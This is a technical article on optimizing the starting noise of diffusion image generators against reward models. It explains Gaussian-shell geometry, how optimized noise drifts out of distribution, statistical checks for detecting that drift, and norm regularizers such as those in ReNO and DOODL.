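# Keeping optimized diffusion noise in distribution

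## Noise optimization and the shape of Gaussian noise

A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into a picture. It trains on pictures mixed with Gaussian noise in varying proportions, learning to estimate the noise in each mixture. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and a written prompt, then removes the noise it estimates, over many small steps or, in newer models, all at once. The same prompt yields a different picture for each draw of noise, and some of these pictures are better than others. Noise optimization keeps the network's weights fixed and searches for starting noise that leads to a picture with a high score. The score usually comes from a second network that predicts what people like.

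The search reliably raises scores, but it can also turn the starting noise into something that random sampling would almost never produce. The pictures then tend to have artifacts that the score does not penalise. Understanding how this happens requires knowing what the search changes and what Gaussian noise looks like in many thousands of dimensions.

### From noise vector to image

The whole generator can be treated as a function x = G(z, p) that turns a noise vector z and a prompt p into an image x. The entries of z are d independent draws from the standard Gaussian distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. In most current generators, the network produces a small array of numbers, called a latent, and a separate decoder expands it into pixels. The appendix of *StressDream* (2026), a paper on steering video models for robots and self-driving cars, gives the latent of Stable Video Diffusion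 as four channels at one eighth of the frame's height and width. Stable Diffusion's image models share this layout, so SDXL-Turbo, which makes 512×512 images, starts from d = 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. For FLUX, a larger and more recent model, *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (Hwang, Kim and Sung, 2025) gives d = 65,536.

The variables the search can change depend on how the generator turns noise into an image. A one-step model is a network distilled to approximate a slower one in a single pass, and its only random input is z. A deterministic multi-step sampler runs the network T times, often 50, but adds no further randomness, so the initial noise still fully determines the image and the search again has d numbers to adjust.

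A stochastic sampler adds fresh Gaussian noise at every step. In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) optimize all of this added noise together with the initial noise, which makes about T times d numbers, or some 820,000 for 50 steps at d = 16,384. For suitable values of the added noise, the stochastic sampler reproduces the deterministic one exactly, so the best reward over all the noise is at least as high as the best reward over the initial noise alone. The reward also rose faster in their experiments. But these maxima are taken over all possible vectors, including ones that don't look like noise, and a search with fifty times as many numbers to adjust has more ways to reach such vectors.

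### Gradient ascent on a reward

A reward r assigns a number to an image, often in view of the prompt. Composing it with the generator gives a reward on noise vectors, which Chang and Ye (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment*, write as R(z) = r(G(z, p)). Gradient ascent then repeats one step:

z ← z + η ∇R(z)

where η is the step size. The chain rule supplies the gradient. If g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the image, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to z, then ∇R(z) = Jᵀg. In practice one runs the generator and the reward model forwards, backpropagates through both, and updates z while every weight stays fixed. Tang and colleagues prove that such a step cannot lower the average reward as long as R is smooth and η is small enough (below 2/L, where L bounds how fast the gradient changes).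 The guarantee covers the score alone. Nothing in the proof ties z to the distribution from which it came.

Optimizing pixels directly can produce adversarial examples, which satisfy a classifier without visibly changing what the image shows. Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) give this as a reason to optimize the noise instead in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*. A step in noise space moves the image by roughly η J Jᵀ g, which excludes directions in which the generator cannot move its output. In *D-Flow*, Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues (2024) show that for a broad class of diffusion and flow models, J is built from covariances of the training data, so the image tends to move along directions in which real data vary. They call this effect an implicit regularization. Their result assumes that the network has been trained to its minimal loss, which is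 least likely to hold for inputs unlike anything in its training.

Five reward models recur in experiments on noise optimization:

- CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt, by comparing the two in the representation of CLIP, a network trained on captioned images.
- Aesthetic Score predicts how highly people would rate the look of an image. It takes no account of the prompt.
- PickScore, which builds on CLIP, predicts which image people would choose among several made from the same prompt.
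- HPSv2, the second version of the Human Preference Score, makes the same kind of prediction from a different collection of human choices.
- ImageReward also predicts human preference, but builds on BLIP, another network for images and text.

In tests by Tang and colleagues, ordinary images from Stable Diffusion v1.5 averaged 5.37 on Aesthetic Score, 0.278 on HPSv2 and 21.1 on PickScore, which all use different scales. Optimizing the noise for a few minutes per image, with one score at a time as the target, raised these averages to 8.59, 0.324 and 25.1.

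The target reward is the score that the search optimizes, and a held-out reward is a score used only to check the result. The check is weaker when both rewards are derived from the same model. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) reports that PickScore and HPSv2 use the same CLIP backbone. An image that exploits a flaw in that backbone may well score higher on both.

### Origins

In 2023, Wallace and colleagues introduced DOODL, which they describe as the first method to optimize diffusion noise directly. Plain backpropagation through 50 sampling steps would have taken close to a terabyte of memory, so they used an invertible sampler that can recompute its intermediate states. Later that year, Karunratanakul, Preechakul and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Diffusion Noise Can Serve As Universal Motion Priors*, applied the idea to human motion and found that an ordinary deterministic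 sampler was enough. They called their method DNO, for Diffusion Noise Optimization; Tang and colleagues use the same abbreviation for Direct Noise Optimization. In early 2024, D-Flow extended the approach to flow models in general, but it took 5 to 15 minutes per sample and up to 40 for large models. Eyring and colleagues then switched to one-step models, which cut the time to between 20 and 50 seconds per image. Work in late 2026 concentrates on such fast generators. Chang and Ye handle rewards without gradients, and Kim, Kim and Ye (2026), in *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models*, train a model to propose the correction to the noise, so generation requires no search.

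Researchers have worried about drift since the method was introduced. Wallace and colleagues rescaled the noise to its original length after every step to keep it on what they called the "gaussian shell".

### The Gaussian shell

The shell follows from the mean and variance of the squared length of z, which is z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d². Each term has mean 1, because that is the variance of a standard Gaussian variable. Each term has variance 3 − 1² = 2, because the fourth power of a standard Gaussian variable has mean 3. The terms are independent, so their means and variances add, and the squared length has mean d and standard deviation √(2d).

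A small change in the squared length changes the length by that amount divided by 2√d, so the standard deviation of the length is about √(2d) / (2√d) = 1/√2, or 0.71, regardless of dimension. *StressDream* gives the exact variance, d − 2[Γ((d+1)/2) / Γ(d/2)]², where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. This variance tends to 1/2 as d grows, and the standard deviation is already 0.70 at d = 10. The shell's radius therefore grows with d while its thickness stays nearly constant. A table in *SunBURST* (Wolfson, 2026), a work on Bayesian computation, shows the thickness falling from 24% of the radius at d = 10 to 2.2% at d = 1,000.

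| | SDXL-Turbo (512×512) | FLUX |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension d | 16,384 | 65,536 |
| Typical length √d | 128 | 256 |
| Standard deviation of the length | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Range holding about 99.7% of draws | 125.9 to 130.1 | 253.9 to 258.1 |
| Standard deviation relative to the length | 0.55% | 0.28% |

A concentration inequality in *StressDream* implies that, at d = 16,384, at most one Gaussian draw in a million has a length outside the range from 124 to 132.

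In practice, no draw lands near the zero vector, even though the density of a Gaussian vector is highest there, as in the familiar bell curve. The density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), where ‖z‖ is the vector's length. At d = 16,384, it is e⁸¹⁹² times higher at zero than on the shell, a factor with more than 3,500 digits.

Probability is density times volume, and in high dimensions there is hardly any volume near the centre. *Experiments with Random Projection* (2013) explains that the density falls as one moves outwards, but the surface area of the sphere at radius r grows like r^(d−1), and up to a radius of about √d this growth outpaces the fall in density. Going from radius 64 to radius 128 at d = 16,384, for instance, the density shrinks by a factor of about 10²⁶⁶⁸ while the surface area grows by a factor of about 10⁴⁹³¹. The product r^(d−1) exp(−r²/2) peaks at √(d−1), which is almost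 exactly √d for these dimensions. The effect also appears in much lower dimensions. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (2022) plots the lengths of 2,000 vectors drawn in 40 dimensions, and none comes close to the origin.

The obvious penalty for keeping z probable, its negative log-density, equals ‖z‖²/2 plus a constant, so it pulls z towards zero, far from the region where draws fall. Ben-Hamu and colleagues reject it for this reason, and Chang, Lascheit and colleagues, in *What Is It Like to Be a Noise?*, raise the same objection to any score based on the likelihood of a single point. When Tang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion v1.5 an all-zero vector with the prompt "black duck", the resulting image showed nothing discernible. In the driving videos of *StressDream*, noise of high density but atypical length made people blur or turn into vehicles.

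### Why the right length is not enough

If a search holds the length of z at √d, z already meets information theory's formal definition of a typical draw. A vector belongs to the typical set if its negative log-density per coordinate is close to the distribution's entropy per coordinate, here ½ log(2πe). For a standard Gaussian, the negative log-density per coordinate is ½ log(2π) + ‖z‖²/(2d), so the condition reduces to ‖z‖²/d ≈ 1. *StressDream* presents this definition and then describes typical samples more broadly, as those with a collection of statistics near their expected values. The broader description is the one that matters for noise optimization, because the formula admits every vector of the right length, even if its other statistics are far from their expected values.

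With d = 16,384, the vector whose entries all equal 1 has length 128, so it lies in the middle of the shell, and its density matches that of an ordinary draw. But its average is 1, while the average of an ordinary draw has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, about 0.008. That puts this vector's average 128 standard deviations from the mean. A vector that alternates between +1 and −1 has the same length and an average of 0, but its entries form a stripe pattern that doesn't resemble Gaussian noise.

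Tang and colleagues drew a quarter of the noise vector at random and filled the whole vector with four copies of it. Each entry still follows a Gaussian distribution, and the vector's length is nearly right, since its typical value remains √d and its standard deviation only doubles, to about 1.4. But the resulting image was poor. Hwang and colleagues report a similar comparison on FLUX with the prompt "A car." They matched the distribution of the individual values, the spread of energy over frequencies, or both. Only the vector that matched both gave a clean and realistic picture.

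A Gaussian distribution is symmetric under rotation, so the direction of the all-ones vector is exactly as likely as the direction of any given ordinary draw. Any single direction has probability zero. The all-ones vector is atypical because such a small share of draws have its features. At d = 16,384, vectors whose entries average above 0.05 or below −0.05 turn up about once in six billion draws, whereas vectors with an average near zero and no visible pattern make up almost the entire shell.

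The generator has no such symmetry. It treats z as an array with neighbouring positions and channels, and it was trained only on unstructured draws. Tang and colleagues argue that the network may make large approximation errors on any other input, and that those errors end up in the image. Nothing in gradient ascent prevents it from reaching such inputs. Karunratanakul and colleagues had already observed that many optimization steps tend to correlate neighbouring noise values, which a check on the length of z alone would miss.

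However, no finite list of statistics fully defines the typical set, because one can always construct a vector that passes a given set of tests and fails another. Anyone designing a regularizer for noise optimization must therefore choose which departures from randomness to test for.

### Two kinds of reward hacking

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking in image generators as the reward going up while people judge the images to be worse. Tang and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen.

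A reward shortcut is a weakness of the reward model, which scores some images within the generator's normal range too high. The search finds these images, and they remain hard to tell apart from ordinary output.

Out-of-distribution reward hacking also involves the generator, which produces images it would practically never make from ordinary noise. This can happen even when the generator's weights are fixed, because optimization can make the noise so unusual that the old limits on the output no longer hold. Tang and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy experiment. They trained a small diffusion model to produce points on a ring with a radius between 0.8 and 1.2, then optimized its noise to bring the output close to the point (1.4, 1.4), which lies well outside the ring. After 1,000 gradient steps, every sample had left the ring.

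Tang and colleagues' example with real images uses Stable Diffusion v1.5, the prompt "black duck", and average pixel brightness as the reward. After 50 steps the duck was white. A white duck is a normal image for this model and counts as out of distribution only because the prompt asked for a black one, so whether an image is in distribution always depends on the prompt. Brightness is also an unusually harsh test because it contradicts the prompt. With Aesthetic Score as the reward, the same prompt led to much less drift, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the score penalizing broken images.

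Eyring and colleagues expect a well-calibrated one-step generator to show no reward hacking as long as the noise stays close to its original distribution. This expectation is reasonable for out-of-distribution hacking, because typical noise gives typical images, but it fails for shortcuts. Someone who drew a great many noise vectors from the Gaussian distribution and kept the image with the highest score would run into the same shortcuts. Eyring and colleagues in effect allow for this, since they also combine several reward models so that the search does not overfit to the weaknesses of one.

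## Detecting that the noise has drifted

### How far an optimizer moves the noise

Many noise optimizations replace plain gradient ascent with Adam, an optimizer that sets the size of the step separately for each value. For every value, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and changes the value by

η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient hardly changes from step to step, m is about as large as √v, so the value moves by roughly η each time, however small the gradient is. A value with almost no influence on the reward can therefore move as far as one with a great deal.

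*Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (Hwang and Sung, 2026) ran Adam on FLUX for 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.02. At that rate, a noise value whose gradient never changes sign moves by up to 200 × 0.02 = 4, which is four times the standard deviation of ordinary noise. If the sign is random at every step, most of the movement cancels, and the typical change is about √200 × 0.02 = 0.28.

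If every value changes by 0.28 and the changes are unrelated to the original values, the variances add up to 1 + 0.28² = 1.08, and the vector becomes √1.08 = 1.039 times as long. A vector of length 128 grows to 133, an increase of seven standard deviations of the length of a true draw. A FLUX vector grows from 256 to 266, or fourteen standard deviations. For SDXL-Turbo, Hwang and Sung used 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The same calculation gives a length of 157, about forty standard deviations too long, unless a regularizer or another restriction counteracts the growth.

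The norm of z grows because almost every direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to z, and a perpendicular step δ lengthens z to √(‖z‖² + ‖δ‖²). Only a reward that happens to pull z inwards can offset this growth.

Clipping the gradient helps little with Adam, because Adam divides m by √v, and shrinking all gradients by the same factor shrinks both equally. Clipping works with plain gradient ascent. *StressDream* clips the gradient to a length of at most 1, so a step moves the whole vector by at most η, whereas an Adam step can move it by η√d, or 2.56 at η = 0.02 and d = 16,384. *StressDream* also leaves out momentum (the running average of past gradients), because accumulated updates easily push the noise out of the typical set.

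Real gradients fall between a constant sign and a random one. They are also unlikely to be independent across the noise vector, because neighbouring values influence overlapping parts of the image. When many neighbouring values move in the same direction, the noise acquires a pattern, which can happen long before its length looks unusual.

### Damage from excess length

The most detailed evidence on length comes from inverse problems, which involve reconstructing an image from a degraded measurement, such as a blurred photograph. In *FANO*, Han and Wang (2026) examined SITCOM, an existing method that works through 20 layers of decreasing noise. Each layer adds noise to the current estimate, then adjusts this noisy input until the denoised result matches the measurement.

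Each layer's input can be written as a·x̄ + σ·e, where x̄ is the previous layer's estimate, a and σ are fixed for each layer, and e is a noise vector. Han and Wang tracked r, the length of e divided by its typical length, on 100 photographs of faces. r stayed near 1.00 for the first 18 layers. In the last layer, it averaged 2.9 for nonlinear deblurring and 2.3 for reconstructing an image whose brightness range had been cut off (HDR).

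The fit to the measurement improved in every layer, but the quality of the reconstruction improved for 18 layers and then fell. Han and Wang measured quality as closeness to the true image, in decibels. One image fell from 28.4 decibels at layer 18, with r = 1.01, to 25.1 decibels at the end, with r = 8.2.

Overfitting could have produced the same pattern, since these measurements contained random errors that the search might have fit. Han and Wang repeated the experiment with error-free measurements. The loss of quality in the final layer grew from 0.7 to 3.4 decibels for deblurring and from 0.3 to 0.5 for HDR, so overfitting to the errors cannot be the main cause.

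Han and Wang then tested length by itself. They drew random noise directions, varied only r, and found that the denoiser performed best near r = 1 in every layer. Because an optimized direction is no longer random, they also rescaled the final optimized noise from SITCOM to r = 1 without changing its direction. Average quality rose by 0.49 decibels for deblurring and 0.15 for HDR, recovering about 70% and 50% of the quality lost in the final layer. Excess length therefore accounts for much of the damage in these two tasks, though apparently not all of it. Their method keeps r near 1 during the search.

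Two features of this setting limit what it implies for image generation. First, the vector e is the difference between the input and a·x̄, divided by σ, so errors in the estimate x̄ inflate r, as Han and Wang point out. Second, σ is small in the last layers, so a modest change to the input causes a large change in e. A search over the initial noise doesn't magnify changes in this way, so it would need many more steps, or much larger ones, to reach r = 2.9.

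The example with r = 1.01 also shows that a vector can become improbable, judged by the width of the Gaussian shell, well before the network fails on it. An image of 256×256 pixels in three colours has 196,608 values, so its noise has a typical length of 443, and an excess of 1% is about six standard deviations. A true draw would practically never be that long, yet the reconstruction was still good.

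### Drift at a normal length

The length of the noise would have been a poor warning of drift in the "black duck" example. Tang and colleagues tracked that run with an indicator of how probable the noise's averages and covariances are. After about 20 of the 50 steps, the indicator was close to zero and the duck, which would later turn white, already looked blue. Their brightness experiments used Adam with a learning rate of 0.01, so by then no value should have moved by much more than 0.2. Random changes over 20 steps at this rate would have raised the variance of the noise by only 0.2% and its length by 0.1%. These increases are too small to bring the indicator down, which suggests that many values had moved together.

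The indicator also separated good samples from bad ones in the toy ring experiment, where it was high for points on the ring and close to zero for points that the optimization had driven off it. In a larger test, Tang and colleagues optimized for brightness with prompts for black animals and for darkness with prompts for white ones. Without a regularizer, the images matched their prompts less well, as measured by CLIP score and a second image-text metric, and the indicator tended to fall with these measures. The indicator may track image quality less closely for rewards that don't contradict the prompt.

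Optimized noise can drift out of distribution without changing its mean or standard deviation. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) optimizes noise to restore variety to models whose images have become too similar. The optimized noise still had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but it was no longer white. Most of the change was in the lowest third of the frequencies, which correspond to broad, smooth patterns.

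In that work the drift was useful. Starting from pink noise, which has more power at low frequencies, also made the images more diverse. A vector that fails a statistical test is unlike the noise the model was trained on, but the images it produces may not be worse, so one still has to look at them.

### A checklist for the noise vector

The table lists the values expected from a true draw of SDXL-Turbo's noise, which has four channels of 64×64 values. Each range extends three standard deviations on either side of the mean and contains about 99.7% of true draws.

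| Check | Expected | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 128 | 0.71 | 125.9 to 130.1 |
| Mean of all values | 0 | 0.0078 | −0.023 to 0.023 |
| Mean of each channel | 0 | 0.016 | −0.047 to 0.047 |
| Mean fourth power of the values | 3 | 0.077 | 2.77 to 3.23 |
| Mean product of horizontal neighbours, and of vertical ones | 0 | 0.0079 | −0.024 to 0.024 |
| Mean product of two channels at the same position | 0 | 0.016 | −0.047 to 0.047 |
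| Mean power in each of eight equal frequency bands | 1 | 0.031 | 0.91 to 1.09 |
| Length after merging 2×2 blocks | 64 | 0.71 | 61.9 to 66.1 |
| Length after merging 4×4 blocks | 32 | 0.71 | 29.9 to 34.1 |
| Length after merging 8×8 blocks | 16 | 0.71 | 13.9 to 18.1 |

For other models, the standard deviation is 1/√n for a mean or a mean product and √(96/n) for a mean fourth power, where n is the number of values or pairs averaged. FLUX has four times as many values in total, so the tolerance for its overall mean is half as wide.

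*StressDream* uses a slightly looser limit and rescales the noise only when its length differs from the expected length by more than 3.0. More than 99.99% of true draws stay within that limit.

The mean product of neighbouring values estimates their correlation, because the values have mean 0 and variance 1. It is positive for a smooth pattern, where neighbours tend to rise and fall together, and negative for a fine alternating pattern. Products between channels also matter, because values at the same position can be correlated across all four channels even when neighbours within each channel are not.

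**Frequencies.** A Fourier transform rewrites each channel as a sum of waves, and the power at a frequency is the squared size of its wave. Scaling the transform to preserve the vector's length makes the expected power 1 at every frequency. A proof by Hwang and colleagues implies that the power at almost any single frequency of a true draw has a standard deviation of 1, as large as its mean. Individual powers therefore reveal little, and an exactly flat spectrum would be unusual. Averages over a band vary far less. For a band of n coefficients, the standard deviation of the average is √(2/n), where the 2 appears because the coefficients of a real-valued array come in pairs with equal power.

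The full set of powers in the spectrum can reveal correlation at any distance, including correlation that the products of neighbours miss. Hwang and Sung explain that the powers and the correlations at all distances are Fourier transforms of each other, if the array is treated as wrapping around at its edges. Averaging the powers over wide bands, however, can hide correlation between values far apart. For example, if the right half of every channel repeats the left half, all the power falls on every second horizontal frequency, but the eight band averages stay near 1. Transforming the individual powers back into correlations shows a strong correlation between values 32 positions apart.

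**Coarser scales.** Each 2×2 block can be merged into one value by adding its four values and dividing the sum by 2. The sum of four independent standard Gaussian values has variance 4, so the division restores the variance to 1, and the result is standard Gaussian noise with a quarter as many values. Repeating the merge gives 4×4 blocks, and so on. One can repeat the other checks at each scale, with wider tolerances to account for the smaller number of values.

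Merging makes weak but widespread patterns visible. Suppose the optimizer has raised the left half of every channel by 0.1 and lowered the right half by 0.1. The means stay at 0. The length rises to 128.6 and the mean product of neighbours to 0.01, both within about one standard deviation of normal. The mean power in the lowest of the eight bands rises by 0.08, still inside the range. But when 8×8 blocks are merged, the 64 shifts of 0.1 in each block add up to 6.4, and dividing by 8 leaves a shift of 0.8 in every merged value. The length at that scale rises from 16 to 20.5, more than six standard deviations.

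The table contains 26 numbers, counting every channel, pair of channels, direction and band separately. If they were independent, about one true draw in fifteen would fall outside at least one range. A single value slightly out of range is therefore weak evidence of drift, but a value that keeps moving away from its expected level during optimization is much stronger evidence. It helps to run the same code on a thousand fresh draws first, which gives the real false-alarm rate and exposes mistakes in the scaling of the Fourier transform.

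Saving the starting vector also makes drift easier to detect. *It's Never Too Late* measured the change in each frequency band relative to the initial noise, which removes the chance variation of that draw. Another option is to subtract the starting vector from the optimized one and plot the difference. A pattern with a height of 0.1 is hard to see under noise with a standard deviation of 1 but obvious once that noise is subtracted.

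With a stochastic sampler, each step's noise vector needs its own check, because a check on all of them together can miss one that has drifted. If one of 50 vectors is seven standard deviations too long, the length of all 50 concatenated rises by only about one standard deviation.

Passing every check doesn't prove that a vector is typical. Hwang and colleagues report that the value of their own regularizer can be low even when the noise is not fully Gaussian. They describe finding an efficient and principled measure of Gaussianity as an open problem.

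### Visible symptoms

The simplest check is to plot each noise channel as a greyscale image. A true draw looks like the static on an old television. According to *StressDream*, too much power at low frequencies appears as smooth patterns, and too much at high frequencies appears as rapid oscillations. Correlated values can also produce local patterns that ordinary noise doesn't have.

Drift often appears in the finished images as a change of style or a departure from the prompt. Hwang and colleagues found cartoon-like artifacts when they optimized Aesthetic Score on FLUX without a regularizer. The target reward kept rising over 500 steps while two held-out rewards, HPSv2 and ImageReward, steadily declined.

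The damage from drifted noise can be most visible in the parts of the output that the objective doesn't measure. *InpaintSLat* (2026) keeps one part of a 3D object and regenerates the rest from a prompt, by optimizing the initial noise until the kept part matches the original. With more optimization steps, the kept part still matched well, but the regenerated part became increasingly distorted. For image rewards, this is a reason to check backgrounds, hands, lettering and other details that may barely affect the score.

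Artifacts alone don't show that the noise has drifted, because a reward shortcut can produce them from typical noise. If the noise also fails the checks, drift is the likelier explanation, and the rescaling test by Han and Wang can help narrow down the cause with only one extra generation. The test rescales the optimized vector to length √d, generates the image again, and compares the two images. A clear improvement points to excess length. If the image stays as bad, the cause is more likely a pattern in the noise or the reward itself.

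### Three test vectors

Regularizers differ in which kinds of drift they penalise. Three simple vectors, each with the dimensions of SDXL-Turbo's noise, illustrate the differences.

- The **zero vector** has 0 in every position, so its length is 0.
- The **shifted draw** is an ordinary Gaussian draw with 0.1 added to every value. The mean square of its values is 1 + 0.1² = 1.01, which gives a typical length of 128 × √1.01 = 128.6.
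- The **checkerboard** alternates between +1 and −1 like the squares of a chessboard, in the same arrangement in all four channels. Every square is 1, so its length is exactly √16,384 = 128. Hwang and colleagues use a checkerboard as the starting point for a test of regularizers on FLUX.

Compared with a true draw, the zero vector is 181 standard deviations too short, the shifted draw is 0.9 standard deviations too long, and the checkerboard has exactly the right length.

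## Holding the length of the noise vector

Length is the easiest property of a noise vector to control, and the simplest regularizers control only that. The obvious penalty, the negative log-density, pulls z towards zero. With a weight λ and a step size η, each step of gradient ascent multiplies z by 1 − ηλ, in addition to the reward's update, so a smaller weight slows the shrinkage but doesn't stop it. If ηλ is 0.01, the penalty alone shrinks a vector of length 128 to 77 in fifty steps, which is about 72 standard deviations too short.

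### The likelihood of a length

The way out is to ask how likely the length of z is, instead of how likely z is. The length follows what statisticians call the chi distribution with d degrees of freedom, whose density is proportional to the familiar product of surface area and Gaussian density, r^(d−1) exp(−r²/2). The logarithm of this product is the norm regularizer:

K(z) = (d − 1) log‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2

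The first term favours longer vectors and the second favours shorter ones. The derivative with respect to the length r is (d − 1)/r − r, which is positive below √(d − 1) and negative above it. K therefore peaks at √(d − 1), or 127.996 for d = 16,384. The gradient with respect to the whole vector is

∇K(z) = ((d − 1)/‖z‖² − 1) z

This is z times a number, so the regularizer can only stretch or shrink the vector. It multiplies every value by the same factor and leaves any pattern among them intact.

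The second derivative of K at its peak is −2, whatever the number of dimensions, so a length that is off by a small amount δ lowers K by about δ². The log density of a Gaussian with variance 1/2 falls off in the same way, which agrees with the standard deviation of 0.71 for the length of a true draw. K is about 25 below its peak for a vector of length 133, and nearly 790 below it for one of length 157, which 50 unrestrained Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.1 could produce.

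K is a log-likelihood, so a search should add it to a reward being maximised or subtract it from a loss being minimised. D-Flow labels the same expression the negative log-likelihood, but adding it to a loss would drive the length away from √d.

### From averaging seeds to optimizing rewards

The regularizer was originally a tool for combining noise vectors. In *Norm-guided latent space exploration for text-to-image generation*, Samuel, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2023) wanted to average the noise vectors behind several photographs of a rare object so that Stable Diffusion could make new pictures of it. But the average of k independent draws in d dimensions has a typical length of only √(d/k). For 25 vectors at d = 16,384, that is about 26, compared with 128 for a single draw.

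They first tested how much length matters by fixing a vector's direction and varying its length. As the length moved away from 128 in either direction, the images looked worse and a classifier assigned a smaller share of them to the intended class. FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images for which lower is better, also got worse.

They then compared ways of averaging on 50 object classes. The plain average gave an accuracy of 0% and an FID of 54.9. Rescaling that average to the right length raised the accuracy to 28%, and averaging along the surface of the sphere raised it to 41%. Their own method, which looks for a centre connected to all the vectors by paths through likely lengths, reached 67%, with an FID of 5.5. The rescaled average and the average along the sphere have the same length, so the 13-point gap between them must come from direction. It is harder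 to tell why their own method did better than both, because it defines the average differently and also treats length as a soft constraint.

Ben-Hamu and colleagues applied the regularizer to noise optimization. It helped when they reconstructed images from noisy measurements and when they generated molecules with a chosen property, but they found no need for an explicit penalty in most of their other experiments. Optimization has little to gain from atypical noise when it is fitting a clean measurement, but it may have much to gain when it is maximizing a learned reward. In 2024, Eyring and colleagues made the norm regularizer a standard part of reward optimization in ReNO.

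### ReNO's procedure and results

ReNO works on one-step models and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw z from the Gaussian distribution.
2. Generate the image in one pass and compute R, a weighted sum of four rewards.
3. Compute the gradient of R + 0.01 K(z) with respect to z.
4. If the gradient is longer than 0.1, shrink it to length 0.1.
5. Update the momentum, v ← 0.9 v + η × gradient, and then the noise, z ← z + v.
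6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 50 steps and return the image with the highest R along the way.

The learning rate η is 5 for models that make 512×512 images and 10 for HyperSDXL, which makes 1024×1024 images. The paper's text specifies Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient one step ahead, but its pseudocode uses the ordinary momentum given here. For FLUX-schnell, Eyring and colleagues optimized the noise using one generation step, then ran the same model on the optimized noise with four steps.

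The gains were measured with two benchmarks that don't rely on preference rewards. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position. The colour test of T2I-CompBench uses a network that answers questions about the image. The table shows the scores from 2024, before and after optimization.

| Model | GenEval | T2I-CompBench, colour |
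|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α DMD | 0.45 → 0.59 | 0.38 → 0.64 |
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 → 0.62 | 0.55 → 0.78 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.54 → 0.65 | 0.61 → 0.78 |
| HyperSDXL | 0.56 → 0.65 | 0.65 → 0.79 |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.64 → 0.72 | 0.69 → 0.80 |

In a user study, people preferred the optimized SD-Turbo images to the ordinary ones in up to 77% of comparisons. These are real improvements on held-out measures, but Eyring and colleagues never ran ReNO without the norm regularizer, so the results don't show what it contributed. The short search, the clipped gradient and the choice of the best image also limit the damage from drift.

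At a weight of 0.01, the term subtracts 0.01 δ² from R when the length is off by δ. A length of 138 is fourteen standard deviations too long and lowers R by 1 point. ImageReward, which enters R with a weight of 1, ranges from about −2 to 2 for most images, so a point is a lot to gain from a change of length alone. But the term still allows lengths that a true draw would never have.

The weight has to be chosen together with the learning rate, because a much larger weight would make the length overshoot its target. Near the peak, the gradient of K is about 2δ. With a weight of 1 and a learning rate of 5, a single unclipped step would move the length by 10δ and leave it nine times as far off on the other side. With a weight of 0.01 and the same learning rate, the step removes a tenth of the error.

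Clipping limits the size of each gradient but not the total distance z can move. Each clipped gradient moves z by 0.5 immediately, and momentum eventually increases that movement by up to ten times. If the 50 gradients point in unrelated directions, z ends up about 30 from its starting point, and without K its length would grow from 128 to about 131.5, which is five standard deviations too long. At that length, the weighted regularizer has an inward gradient of 0.07, close enough to the clipping limit to have a noticeable effect. If all 50 gradients pointed the same way, z would move by about 205, more than its initial length.

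The final image can also come from a vector that briefly strayed from the shell, because step 6 picks the image by R alone.

*CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) also optimizes the noise of one-step models and regularizes it to keep it consistent with the model's Gaussian prior. It clips the gradient of each reward separately, so that no single reward dominates the update, and it runs the search from several starting vectors and keeps the best result. On a newer version of T2I-CompBench, the mean score of SD-Turbo rose from 0.39 to 0.57 and that of PixArt-α DMD from 0.35 to 0.58. These gains combine the effects of optimization, repeated starts and a new choice of rewards, so, like ReNO's, they show little about the regularizer's effect.

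### Fixing the length exactly

Instead of penalising a wrong length, one can rule it out. The simplest way is to rescale the vector after every step:

z ← √d · z/‖z‖

Wallace and colleagues did this in DOODL, with the length of the starting vector in place of √d. The alternative is to take steps along the sphere in the first place. This requires removing the part of the gradient g that points along z:

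g′ = g − (g·z/‖z‖²) z

The remainder lies in the tangent space, the flat space that touches the sphere at z. A step in this space leaves the sphere slightly. If z has length 128, a step of length 1 gives a vector of length 128.004. A final rescaling, called a retraction, restores the original length.

With plain gradient ascent, the two methods do almost the same thing, since rescaling cancels the radial part of a step. They differ more under Adam. Its running averages would accumulate radial movement that rescaling then removes, and its division by √v, which varies by coordinate, can move a tangent direction out of the tangent space. Han and Wang address both problems with a spherical version of Adam. They project the gradient, update the running averages, project again after the division, take the step and retract. They then project the running average of the gradient again, because the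 sphere has a different tangent space at the new point.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance*, use another modified Adam, AdamSphere, which keeps z on the sphere throughout. They reconstruct images by optimizing the initial noise of a generator that uses very few steps. With the length fixed, they drop the regularizer and minimize only the squared error of the measurement. They still need to stop early, because the search can fit the random errors in the measurement. To decide when to stop, they withhold some measured values from the search and track the error on them. They return the latest of the iterations with the lowest error on the withheld values.

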